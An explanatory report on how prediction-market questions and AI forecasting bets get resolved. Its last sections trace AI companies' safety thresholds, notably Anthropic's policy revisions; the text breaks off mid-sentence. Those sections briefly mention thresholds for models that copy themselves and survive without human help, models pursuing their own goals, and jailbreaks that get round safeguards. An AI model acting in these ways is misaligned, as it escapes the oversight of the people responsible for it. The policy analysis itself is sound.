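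Private bets go wrong in similar ways. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from a cultured animal product for under $100. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes how "restaurant", "regularly" and "sell" turned out to be unclear as the deadline approached, so an arbiter had to define the question further. That works when both bettors trust the arbiter, but the arbiter chose the definitions when most of the relevant facts were already known.

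Some disputes fit several rows of the table. In late 2025, traders bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its American platform before the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket is struggling with a $59 million bet about itself* (2025). Polymarket could both publish clarifications and decide when to launch. Better wording could have prevented a dispute over the word "launch", but it wouldn't have removed that conflict of interest.

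### How often questions end in dispute

Few questions are disputed. By late October 2025 Wen and colleagues had found 558 disputed events among 140,582 on Polymarket, or about 0.4%. Sport accounted for 31.5% of them, politics for 20.4% and cryptocurrency for 16.7%. The disputed events had drawn $972 million in trading, more than a fifth of it on the question about Zelensky's suit. Polymarket told Devor that 0.21% of its markets had gone to a UMA vote over the previous twelve months. That figure is lower partly because a market with only one dispute can settle without a vote.

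The number of disputes on Polymarket has grown quickly. Osipovich and Kessler (2026) report in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* that more than 1,150 bets had been disputed by mid-May 2026, already more than in all of 2025. Devor counted 354 votes in March, more than three times as many as a year earlier. Outlook Money's *How nine crypto wallets influence billion dollar Polymarket disputes* gives 230 disputed contracts for April, with more than $1 billion in trading between them. These counts are hard to reconcile, probably because some cover disputes and others votes, and because one event can contain several markets. The growth doesn't show that questions have become worse, since Polymarket also handles many more of them.

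Reversals seem to be very rare. Devor mentions one occasion when Polymarket thought the voters had got a question wrong and refunded traders, but the result stood.

It would help to know before a question opens whether it will be disputed. Wen and colleagues asked four language models to tell 549 disputed events from 549 undisputed ones using their rules. The best model was right 57% of the time and GPT-4o 40%, when guessing would have given 50%. The researchers conclude that disputes arise mainly from events in the world, such as conflicting reports, and that the clarity of the rules isn't decisive.

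That conclusion goes somewhat too far. The word "suit" was undefined, but this mattered only because Zelensky wore something near the boundary. It would have caused no trouble if he had stayed in military-style clothes or put on a pinstripe suit and tie. Many undisputed questions must contain equally loose words, so the models had little information to use. Rereading the rules therefore isn't enough. Question writers also have to imagine awkward outcomes, such as a jacket without a tie or a sale disclosed the next morning, and work out how the rules would apply to each one.

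### Voters who have placed bets

On its website, Polymarket calls UMA token holders "an impartial arbiter". Devor examined a random sample of 50 UMA votes and found that 36 included voters with live bets on the question. In every case they voted for the side they had bet on.

A *Wall Street Journal* analysis found a direct financial stake in only about one dispute in five, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. Chance can't explain the difference, because the other newspaper's sample, with 36 cases out of 50, implies a true share of roughly 58% to 83%. The two newspapers probably used different definitions. They may also have differed over which anonymous accounts to attribute to the same person and whether to include disputes that never reached a vote.

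People who vote for their own bets may be sincere, since someone who believes the answer is Yes will buy Yes and vote Yes. But an honest group of voters should include a few who bet early, changed their minds as new evidence came in, and voted against their own bets. Devor found none. Lambur replied that the conflicted votes were too small to change any outcome. That may be true of the sample, but it is less reassuring given the *Journal*'s finding that the ten largest accounts hold more than half the votes in most disputes.

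An earlier DL News analysis found that prominent members of one Discord channel had rarely lost money on disputed markets. One member denied wrongdoing and said people in the channel often disagreed about outcomes.

Kalshi's model is better in that an exchange that only matches buyers with sellers has less reason to favour either side, though Kalshi has interests of its own, including its standing with its regulator. Its customers also have to trust a single company, while Polymarket's can examine the votes.

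### Attempts at reform

Platforms have mostly tried to reduce the number of cases that need a judge. Polymarket settles its questions about short-term price movements with an automatic feed that compares an asset's average price at the start and end of a fixed period. The same prices always give the same answer, and nobody votes. Hyperliquid, a rival that opened its outcome markets in May 2026, extends this approach to other events by having its network's operators run automated newsfeed software, according to The Defiant. Automation removes voters with a stake in the outcome, but someone still has to choose the data source and decide what counts as a match, such as whether a jacket is a suit.

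Language models could take over some of the judging. Wen and colleagues gave five of them 259 disputed markets and told them to use only information from before the UMA decision. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the voters' verdict in 232 cases (89.6%), and GPT-4o matched it in 78%. These figures measure agreement with voters, who may have been wrong, and the researchers didn't compare the models with a simple rule such as always answering No. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* proposes using models as a middle layer and passing ambiguous cases to people. A model has no bet on the outcome, but someone with a lot at stake would have a strong reason to plant misleading web pages for it to find.

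Polymarket doesn't allow its clarifications to change a question's "fundamental intent", and it publishes them where every voter can see them. But in the Strategy case, traders disagreed about that intent. The limit didn't help, because Polymarket both wrote the clarification and judged whether it stayed within the limit. Polymarket's newer American platform doesn't use UMA votes, but most of the company's trading still takes place on the international one.

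The CFTC approved a rule on event contracts on 4 December 2026. According to a letter from Kalshi's lawyer William Havemann, quoted by Sieroty, the rule favours contracts on the overall results of sports events, especially those with "objective and verifiable settlement criteria". It rejects contracts on player injuries and referees' decisions, which are easier for one person to fix. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, so it cannot yet have affected the number of disputes.

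### The letter and the intent

A resolver can follow the letter of a question, even when the result seems silly, or its intent, which means considering what the question was for. Metaculus leans towards the letter. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* says that Metaculus questions fairly often resolve against the commonsense answer because of what most people would call a technicality. Question authors on Manifold have more freedom to follow the intent.

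Literal resolution makes the result predictable. Traders can read the rules before betting, and they gain little by lobbying the resolver afterwards. Outsiders can compare the verdict with the text, which limits how far a biased resolver can distort it. However, forecasters have to spend effort on the wording, and the forecast may no longer answer the question people care about.

Suppose a company has a 40% chance of selling bitcoin by a deadline, and a 50% chance of disclosing the sale in time if it does. If only the sale has to happen before the deadline, a Yes share is worth 40 cents. If the disclosure has to come in time as well, it is worth

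0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

or 20 cents. If traders think the resolver is equally likely to choose either reading, the price should be about 30 cents, which is the probability of neither event. Someone who looks up the market to find out whether the company will sell gets a misleading answer, although every trader has behaved sensibly.

Resolving by intent should make forecasts about the event rather than the question's wording. It rewards knowledge of the company over knowledge of the small print, and it can handle surprises that no author could have listed. The commenter adds that if every question needed Metaculus' precision, many people wouldn't bother to ask one, which would also be a loss. But resolving by intent means traders have to forecast the resolver's sympathies, and the losing side always has grounds to argue. Polymarket's voters are a poor choice to judge intent because they are anonymous,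 some have bets, and all lose money if they vote against the majority.

A question's author and its traders can also have different intentions. Kalshi wrote the Khamenei carve-out because it didn't intend to pay on a death, while many of its customers intended to bet on whether he would lose power by any means. A resolver who appeals to "the intent" has to choose between the author's purpose and the traders' understanding. Mentioning the exception in the market's title would have prevented most of this problem, which resembles Tesla's use of the name "Full Self-Driving" with a disclaimer elsewhere.

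A question's literal wording does not always settle how it should resolve. In the suit dispute, both sides could claim to be applying the word "suit" as written. Question writers can avoid this by specifying in advance whose usage counts, such as a particular newspaper's description.

When the stakes are large, it is safer to resolve questions literally by default, provided the rules also state the question's purpose and when the resolver may use it to fill a gap. A reputable Manifold author with only play money at stake can reasonably rely on intent more often. Traders need to know which approach applies before they bet. Traders in Polymarket's Strategy market did not learn how the platform read the rule until 1 June, after the deadline.

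## Forecasting questions and bets about AI milestones

Questions about AI milestones tend to stay open for years. Polymarket's bitcoin traders had their answer within days of the deadline, but Metaculus opened its two best-known AGI questions in 2020 and still had both open in July 2026. In that time, a contest one question refers to stopped running, and AI developers lost interest in several of the tests in the questions. Even a carefully written question can become hard to settle this way.

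### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Anthony Aguirre (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set the easier standard. Aguirre is a co-founder of Metaculus. According to a 2023 copy of the rules, Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a system must meet four criteria that a typical college-educated person could easily meet:

1. Reliably pass a text-only Turing test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots.
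2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which the solver works out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
3. Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

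One system has to do all of this. It must be integrated enough to, for instance, explain its exam answers or report its progress in the game, so a developer can't qualify by bundling four specialised programs together.

*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) set a harder standard. Manifold's question of the same name copies the criteria and describes them as "completable by at least some humans". The criteria also require a single system. The table gives the scores recorded in *Forecasting AGI* (Ånestrand, 2025).

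| Question | Criterion | State of play |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Loebner-style Turing test | Models have passed similar tests, but the prize last ran in 2019 |
| Weakly general | 90% on Winograd schemas | Almost certainly within reach, but developers rarely report it |
| Weakly general | 75th percentile in SAT mathematics | GPT-4 scored well above this in 2023 |
| Weakly general | 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* | No known pass |
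| General | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No known pass |
| General | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or equivalent | No known pass |
| General | 90% average on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and at least 75% in each | Models have passed the average, but the minimum is doubtful |
| General | 90% on APPS, a set of programming problems, with one attempt each | Unclear, because most leading models skip the test |

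Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School counted three of the four weaker criteria as met, leaving only the Atari game. His tally is slightly generous. He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, but the question requires a single system to meet all the criteria. GPT-3 also scored just under 90% on the original Winograd problems and about 78% on Winogrande, the harder set that Aguirre suggested. A 2026 model would very likely pass all three tests, but nobody gains much by checking.

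A hundred hours of the game at 60 frames a second is 21.6 million frames. A program that OpenAI published in 2018 sometimes found all 24 rooms, but it needed many times that much practice and could do nothing else. A modern language model has probably read walkthroughs of the game, so a pass would be weaker evidence of learning now than in 2020.

The SAT criterion once guarded against this kind of head start by requiring that the training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders couldn't have checked this, and Metaculus has since dropped the clause. The change looks bad because it makes a Yes easier to reach and came after GPT-4 had the required score, but a condition that nobody can verify is a defect whichever way the forecast is going.

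The prize contest behind the Turing test criterion no longer has an organiser. Aguirre asked only for a test "of the type" that would win the prize, so another contest could count, but somebody has to decide whether five minutes of chat is enough. Commercial models can also fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence. If a judge asks for instructions for making a weapon, a model's refusal in its maker's usual phrases would identify it as a machine, so even a system that everyone agrees is AGI could fail this criterion.

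On the harder question, Ånestrand thought in February 2025 that robotics and APPS were the furthest from completion. A less obvious problem with the MMLU minimum is that a system could lose marks for correct answers. Researchers who checked MMLU in 2024 found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined.

A developer doesn't have to run all these tests in public. Under the 2023 rules for the weaker question, a "confident credible statement" by the developer is enough, and if people dispute it, Aguirre and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. Forecasters are therefore partly predicting whether a company will make such a statement.

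### Quoting the median as a date for AGI

People quote these questions because they offer a single, regularly updated date from more than 1,700 forecasters. The date is a median, so the forecasters collectively think the milestone is as likely to come before it as after it. The weaker question's web address still contains "artificial general intelligence", although its title now uses "weakly general AI". Few people who see the date in a chart or headline will read the question's criteria, including the Atari game.

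| Source and date | Median for "weakly general AI" | Median for "general AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | |
| Metaculus, February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 |
| Aguirre, October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between December 2024 and June 2026, the median forecast for the weaker milestone stayed about two years away, even though AI kept improving. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with results over roughly the same period and finds that most people, including Todd, had expected slower progress. The milestone most likely stayed two years away because forecasters who read the rules noticed that nobody was attempting the remaining tests, though new forecasters with different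 views may also have joined. The median then moved more than nine months earlier, so any single reading is weak evidence.

The structure of the question makes the date hard to interpret. If *T*₁ to *T*₄ are the dates on which one system can first meet each criterion, in addition to those before it, the question settles at

max(*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *T*₄) + *D*

where *D* is the delay before somebody demonstrates or announces it. The slowest criterion and the delay determine the answer. If each criterion had an independent 80% chance of being within reach by some date, the chance for all four would be only 41%. In practice progress on one criterion tends to accompany progress on another, so the true figure would be higher, but it couldn't exceed 80%.

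The criteria can be too lenient or too strict. All of the tasks are short, so a system could pass them and still be unable to hold down an office job for a month. A system that did most of the world's office work could leave the harder question unresolved because it couldn't build a model car. Some forecasters probably ignore the rules and predict their own idea of AGI, and the median mixes their answers with everyone else's. A small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that its author would not feel comfortable using the term "AGI" for the first system to pass. Only a handful of people traded, so the market illustrates the concern but is weak evidence for it.

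Other definitions give very different dates. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) compares the undefined prediction "AGI 2027", from the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, with a forecast by LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters. LEAP defines AGI as beating the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the human cost, and its median forecast is 2050. The forecasters differ as well as the definitions, so the wording can't explain the whole gap. But only LEAP's forecast is defined clearly enough for a reader to know what would prove it wrong. The missing definition in "AGI 2027" is unfortunate because Benaich grades his predictions every year and says that one with several conditions must meet them all.

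### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) looks easy to define because the organisers set new problems every year, mark the answers out of 42 and announce the score needed for gold. In July 2025, OpenAI and then Google DeepMind reported scores of 35, the minimum for gold that year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that scores public predictions, counts Google's result as a hit.

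Some earlier bets had stricter terms. The IMO Grand Challenge, which AI researchers set up in 2019, required formal proofs that a computer could check.

| | Grand Challenge | DeepMind, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Formal | Mostly formal, after people translated the problems | Ordinary prose | Ordinary prose |
| Time | Same as contestants | Up to three days | Same as contestants | Same as contestants |
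| Marker | Proof-checking software | Two mathematicians | Three former medallists | The IMO's own coordinators |
| Code public before the contest | Required | No | No | No |
| Score | Gold needed | 28, one point short | 35 | 35 |

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the harder Metaculus question, had a bet that depended on this difference. He and Tamay Besiroglu bet that no more than one of several feats would happen by the end of 2025. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists one of them as "a gold medal for the IMO Grand Challenge", provided the problems weren't in the training data. Neither 2025 result meets the Grand Challenge's rules as written, since the proofs were in prose and the code was private. The results probably do satisfy the intent of those rules, because the formal rules mainly existed to make marking reliable, and the IMO's coordinators are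 reliable markers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, recorded odds instead of betting money. Yudkowsky gave an AI gold by 2025 more than a 16% chance, and Christiano gave it less than 8%. An observer who trusted both equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky's view by at least two to one, which is a meaningful but modest update. Before the July results made the question moot, commenters on the related Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, argued over how to treat a model that appeared after the summer contest. One thought it fair to test such a model on July's problems if it hadn't seen them, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the "technical capability" existing by the end of the year.

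### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The bet is still open, and the loser's $10,000 will go to a charity of the winner's choice.

The bet's rules are much stricter than those of the tests that models have passed so far. Each of three judges interviews the computer and three people by text. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four participants by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. A committee chooses the participants, and consists of a representative of each bettor and a third member.

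Two-hour interviews give judges time to find weaknesses that a five-minute chat would miss. But three judges are very few. If each judge independently has a 30% chance of being fooled, the computer will fool at least two of them with probability

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 0.22

The ranking requirement makes it harder to pass by luck. The rules have aged well partly because they describe the whole test and don't rely on an outside contest such as the Loebner Prize, though somebody still has to organise the test before the deadline.

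### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed at the end of 2024 to a bet on ten tasks. If AI systems can do eight of them by the end of 2027, in the opinion of a panel of judges, Gary Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Miles Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. In brief, the tasks are:

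1. Watch a new film and follow its plot, characters and jokes.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about it.
3. Write engaging short biographies without inventing facts.
4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books.
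8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage would need to be about 91% confident of winning to expect to break even at those odds. In early 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning.

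Brundage wins only if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks. Tasks 7 to 9 require work of prize-winning quality, and there are only seven others, so he needs at least one of the three. A reader objected in a comment on Marcus and Brundage's post that these tasks go well beyond AGI. The whole bet may depend on whether the judges think a screenplay is good enough for an Oscar, a standard on which film critics rarely agree.

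On the day Astra launched, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That claim became harder to maintain within days, when Astra formalised OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Task 10 describes this kind of work, but one proof doesn't show that Astra can formalise an arbitrary one. Words such as "reliably" and "almost any" in the other tasks are similarly open to dispute, because the summary terms give no error rate.

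Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped write the ten-domain definition of AGI but cited the bet when Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived. The charge is weak on timing, since Marcus published the tasks almost two years before Astra, but stronger on logic. According to the AGI Society, he and Brundage offered eight successes as strong evidence of generality. A system can be general without that evidence, just as a person can be intelligent without having written a decent screenplay.

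### Markets on "the best AI model"

In 2025, Polymarket ran monthly markets on which company had the best AI model, and settled them using the leaderboard of LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for one. The rules specified which page to check at noon, and broke ties by the alphabetical order of the companies' names. Settlement was quick, but the markets measured popularity with LMArena's visitors at that time rather than which model was best in any broader sense.

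Companies can tune models to rank higher on leaderboards based on user votes. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 that Meta had optimised for conversation reached second place on Chatbot Arena. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), published the same month, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the launch. Picking the top scorer raises the reported score even if all the variants are equally good. With 27 such variants and a random voting error of about 10 points in each score, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

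The choice of leaderboard can change which model ranks first. In September 2026, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Epoch AI's index put GPT-6 Astra clearly first. Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points, level with OpenAI's previous model and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 66. A Metaculus question avoided this problem because its title asked only for the highest score on the Artificial Analysis index on 31 August 2026.

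### Markets on whether a company will announce AGI

A question about an announcement looks easier to settle than one about the technology. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, predicted in 2025 that one or more companies would probably claim AGI in 2026 or 2027. Metaculus hosted two narrower questions. One asked whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of GPT-5's release that the model was AGI, and it resolved No. The other asked whether a major lab would claim in 2025 to have developed AGI, and forecasters put the chance at 1% that October.

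Both periods had ended before Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026, so neither question had to be resolved using his words, which would have been awkward to judge. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. OpenAI's written announcement began by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

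| What a question might require | Would Brockman's words be enough? |
|---|---|
| An OpenAI executive says publicly that AGI has arrived | Yes |
| OpenAI officially announces that it has achieved AGI | Probably not, because he gave it as a personal view |
| OpenAI claims that a named model is AGI | Doubtful, because he said only that it "might be about this model" |

A trader holding Yes would have had a reasonable case on the second wording, because the speaker was the company's president and was talking at its own briefing. The question's author could have prevented the dispute by specifying who speaks for OpenAI and whether "I think" counts.

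Even a clear answer to whether a company has announced AGI would give forecasters more information about the company's incentives than about its models. For example, when OpenAI and Microsoft dropped their AGI clause in April 2026, the chance of an announcement could have risen without any change in the technology.

### Expert agreement or a named test

A Manifold user based the question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* on the weaker Metaculus forecast, whose date was then 18 October 2025. The question would resolve Yes if weak AGI had been reached "and is agreed upon by industry experts". The price once stood at 29%. One trader bet No because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the single-system requirement, evidently assuming that Metaculus' criteria applied. Another declined to bet, saying that industry experts are biased, and asked for a definition instead.

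The objection is fair. The rule doesn't say which experts count or how many must agree, and people who work in the industry often own shares in its companies. But expert agreement has an advantage over the Metaculus criteria, because experts could recognise an extraordinary system that had never played an Atari game, or discount one that had memorised the tests.

Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) asked about François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, an earlier version of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3. It resolved to 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced a score of 87.5% for its o3 model. The four forecasters' median had been July 2026, which was too late. But o3 had used far more computing power than the ARC Prize contest allowed, and a cheaper run had scored 75.7%. Although the title gave a precise score, whether o3 had reached it depended on a cost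 limit that the title didn't mention. Chollet didn't accept that o3 was generally intelligent, but the question could be resolved without settling that.

Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) relied on the contest's announced winners, which left little to dispute. A team of Nvidia researchers won with a score of about 24%. The contest's limits on computing power and internet access kept out the leading commercial models, so the result was a poor guide to how the world's AI companies ranked.

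A large advantage of named tests over expert agreement is that forecasters find out how wrong they were. They can't learn this from a question that ends in an argument about "weak AGI". Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He concluded from such misses that he had given too little weight to the faster trend since 2024, and he reports that his later forecasts were better.

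### Which criteria have lasted

The Olympiad has held up best as a milestone. Its organisers run it for teenagers and don't depend on AI companies, and they write new problems each year, so a developer can't train on the answers. It also has experienced markers and human contestants to compare AI against. Gold is no longer a hard target for AI, but people can still agree on what it meant in 2025.

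The SAT criterion is still usable even though the exam has moved from paper to computer, because Aguirre specified the version from about 2015 to 2020 and the old exam papers are enough to test it. Barnett's "or equivalent" similarly keeps his criterion usable if shops stop selling the model Ferrari, but it leaves room for dispute over what is equivalent.

The weakest criteria depended on other people staying interested. The Loebner Prize depended largely on Hugh Loebner, who died in 2016. APPS and Winogrande depended on developers advertising their scores, and developers stopped when newer tests became more impressive. *Montezuma's Revenge* has not changed, so a platform with 1,800 forecasters waiting on the result could pay someone to run the test.

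## Capability thresholds that trigger obligations

A trigger threshold is a milestone that, when crossed, brings a duty, a cost or a change of rights. For example, an AI company whose model crosses one of its own safety thresholds may have to delay a product or pay for stronger security, which gives the company a reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed. The company usually also defines the threshold, runs the tests and decides what crossing will require, so it can avoid these obligations without misreporting any results.

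METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published safety policies for their most advanced models. Their thresholds typically concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Automated research is the hardest to define because the worry is that AI could improve faster than people can check it, which is less specific than helping someone build a biological weapon.

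### How the companies define automated AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold that can be crossed in two ways. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or progress could show "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly accounting for much of the doubling. The normal rate is either the fastest Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI or the rate it would expect without that help, whichever is higher.

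Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, and progress compounds. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, the year's gain is 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model is "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets one threshold for AI that has roughly doubled the pace of progress and another for AI that could replace any Google team working to improve AI.

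| | Anthropic | OpenAI, Critical | Google DeepMind, 2025 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of speed | Capability gained per year | Time per model generation | Pace of AI progress |
| Compared with | Fastest sustained pace without much AI help | 2024 | 2020 to 2024 |
| Cut-off | 2 times | 5 times | About 2 times |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
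| What follows | Planned work on security, monitoring and alignment | Safeguards during development as well as before release | Tighter security, and a safety review before large internal deployments |

A company improving its models three times as fast as in 2024 would probably have crossed Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds but not OpenAI's Critical threshold. Google DeepMind's threshold requires that a model "has been used" to speed up progress, while Anthropic can act on what it expects.

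Outside reviewers have complained more about who decides whether a threshold has been crossed than about how the thresholds are worded. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the lower, "tracked" levels that Google DeepMind added in April 2026, but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that when OpenAI assessed GPT-5.5, it used outside evaluators for biology and cyberattacks but not for self-improvement. It also objects that OpenAI has never defined which safeguards would satisfy the Critical standard. If that is right, nobody can tell in advance what OpenAI would have to do once a model crossed the line.

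### Anthropic's revisions since 2023

Anthropic's threshold is the easiest to track across revisions because the company publishes old versions and a change log. The first policy, in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, and to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

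After a year, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had failed several times to meet the letter of this policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. The October 2024 revision then extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had made teams favour frequent tests over good ones. A critic could object that Anthropic had relaxed a deadline it had already missed. Both may be right, but outsiders can debate the change only because Anthropic reported its failures under the old rule.

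The same revision downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. Reaching it would now prompt further tests instead of stronger safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that the abilities it originally had in mind didn't justify ASL-3. The revision also added the first AI research threshold, which a model would cross if it could do the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically accelerate progress.

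In March 2025 Anthropic split that threshold in two. A model that could automate entry-level research would require ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. A model that could cause dramatic acceleration would require at least ASL-4 security. Anthropic also dropped its promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below, explaining that capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". The journalist Garrison Lovely saw this as backpedalling, since Anthropic was about to release its first ASL-3 model without having defined ASL-4.

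The most awkwardly timed change came on 14 May 2025, when Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal a model, from the people its ASL-3 security had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic's reason was that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards) was more likely to cause this than a theft. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard at the last minute in order to meet it. Anthropic's reason is sensible and doesn't depend on the launch date, but its log doesn't record whether the company could have met the old standard, which a reader would need to know to judge the objection.

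On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level research threshold, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and with it the entry-level threshold. The new threshold concerned the work of large, top-tier research teams. In the current version, Anthropic concedes that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure" thresholds might be sensible, although it had just removed one.

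The rewrite also changed what Anthropic must do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic now separates its own plans from a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. For instance, security strong enough to resist the best-resourced attackers is a recommendation. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the latest models. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if all its main competitors can make strong arguments that their own models are safe.

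GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* takes a mixed view of the change. The research group thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding public risk reports like Anthropic's new ones.

Two later changes concerned the word "double". The February wording could be taken to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant doubling the rate at which capabilities improve. Anthropic called this a minor clarification on its website, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" in the policy's own change log. In July it ruled out another reading. If a chip shortage would have halved progress but AI tools kept it at its usual pace, AI would have doubled the rate compared with what it would otherwise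 have been. Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed in that case, because the existing trend might simply continue. Anthropic wrote that the threshold, which is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, "has proven difficult to operationalize". One objection is that a company in this position would depend on AI for half its progress, which is a reason for close supervision whatever the overall pace.

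Four months after that change, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, which counts against the suspicion that it was redrafting the definition to avoid crossing it. By then, however, crossing the threshold required less of Anthropic than it would have a year earlier. Anyone checking a trigger threshold for goalpost shifting should therefore compare the obligations in each version as well as the definitions.

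### How Anthropic judged its models

Anthropic once relied on sets of research tasks to show that a model was well below its threshold. The Opus 4.6 system card (the safety report published with the model) stated that the model had saturated most of these tests, meaning its scores were too high to rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its decision about the threshold mainly on a survey of staff.

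| Model | Date | Staff who thought it could replace an entry-level researcher | Median gain in their own productivity | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0 of 18 | 100% | 220% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 100% | 152% |

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked whether the model could become a replacement within three months with better supporting software. A unanimous No from 16 people is less conclusive than it looks. If 17% of all the company's researchers would have said Yes, a random sample of 16 would still have contained none of them about one time in twenty, since

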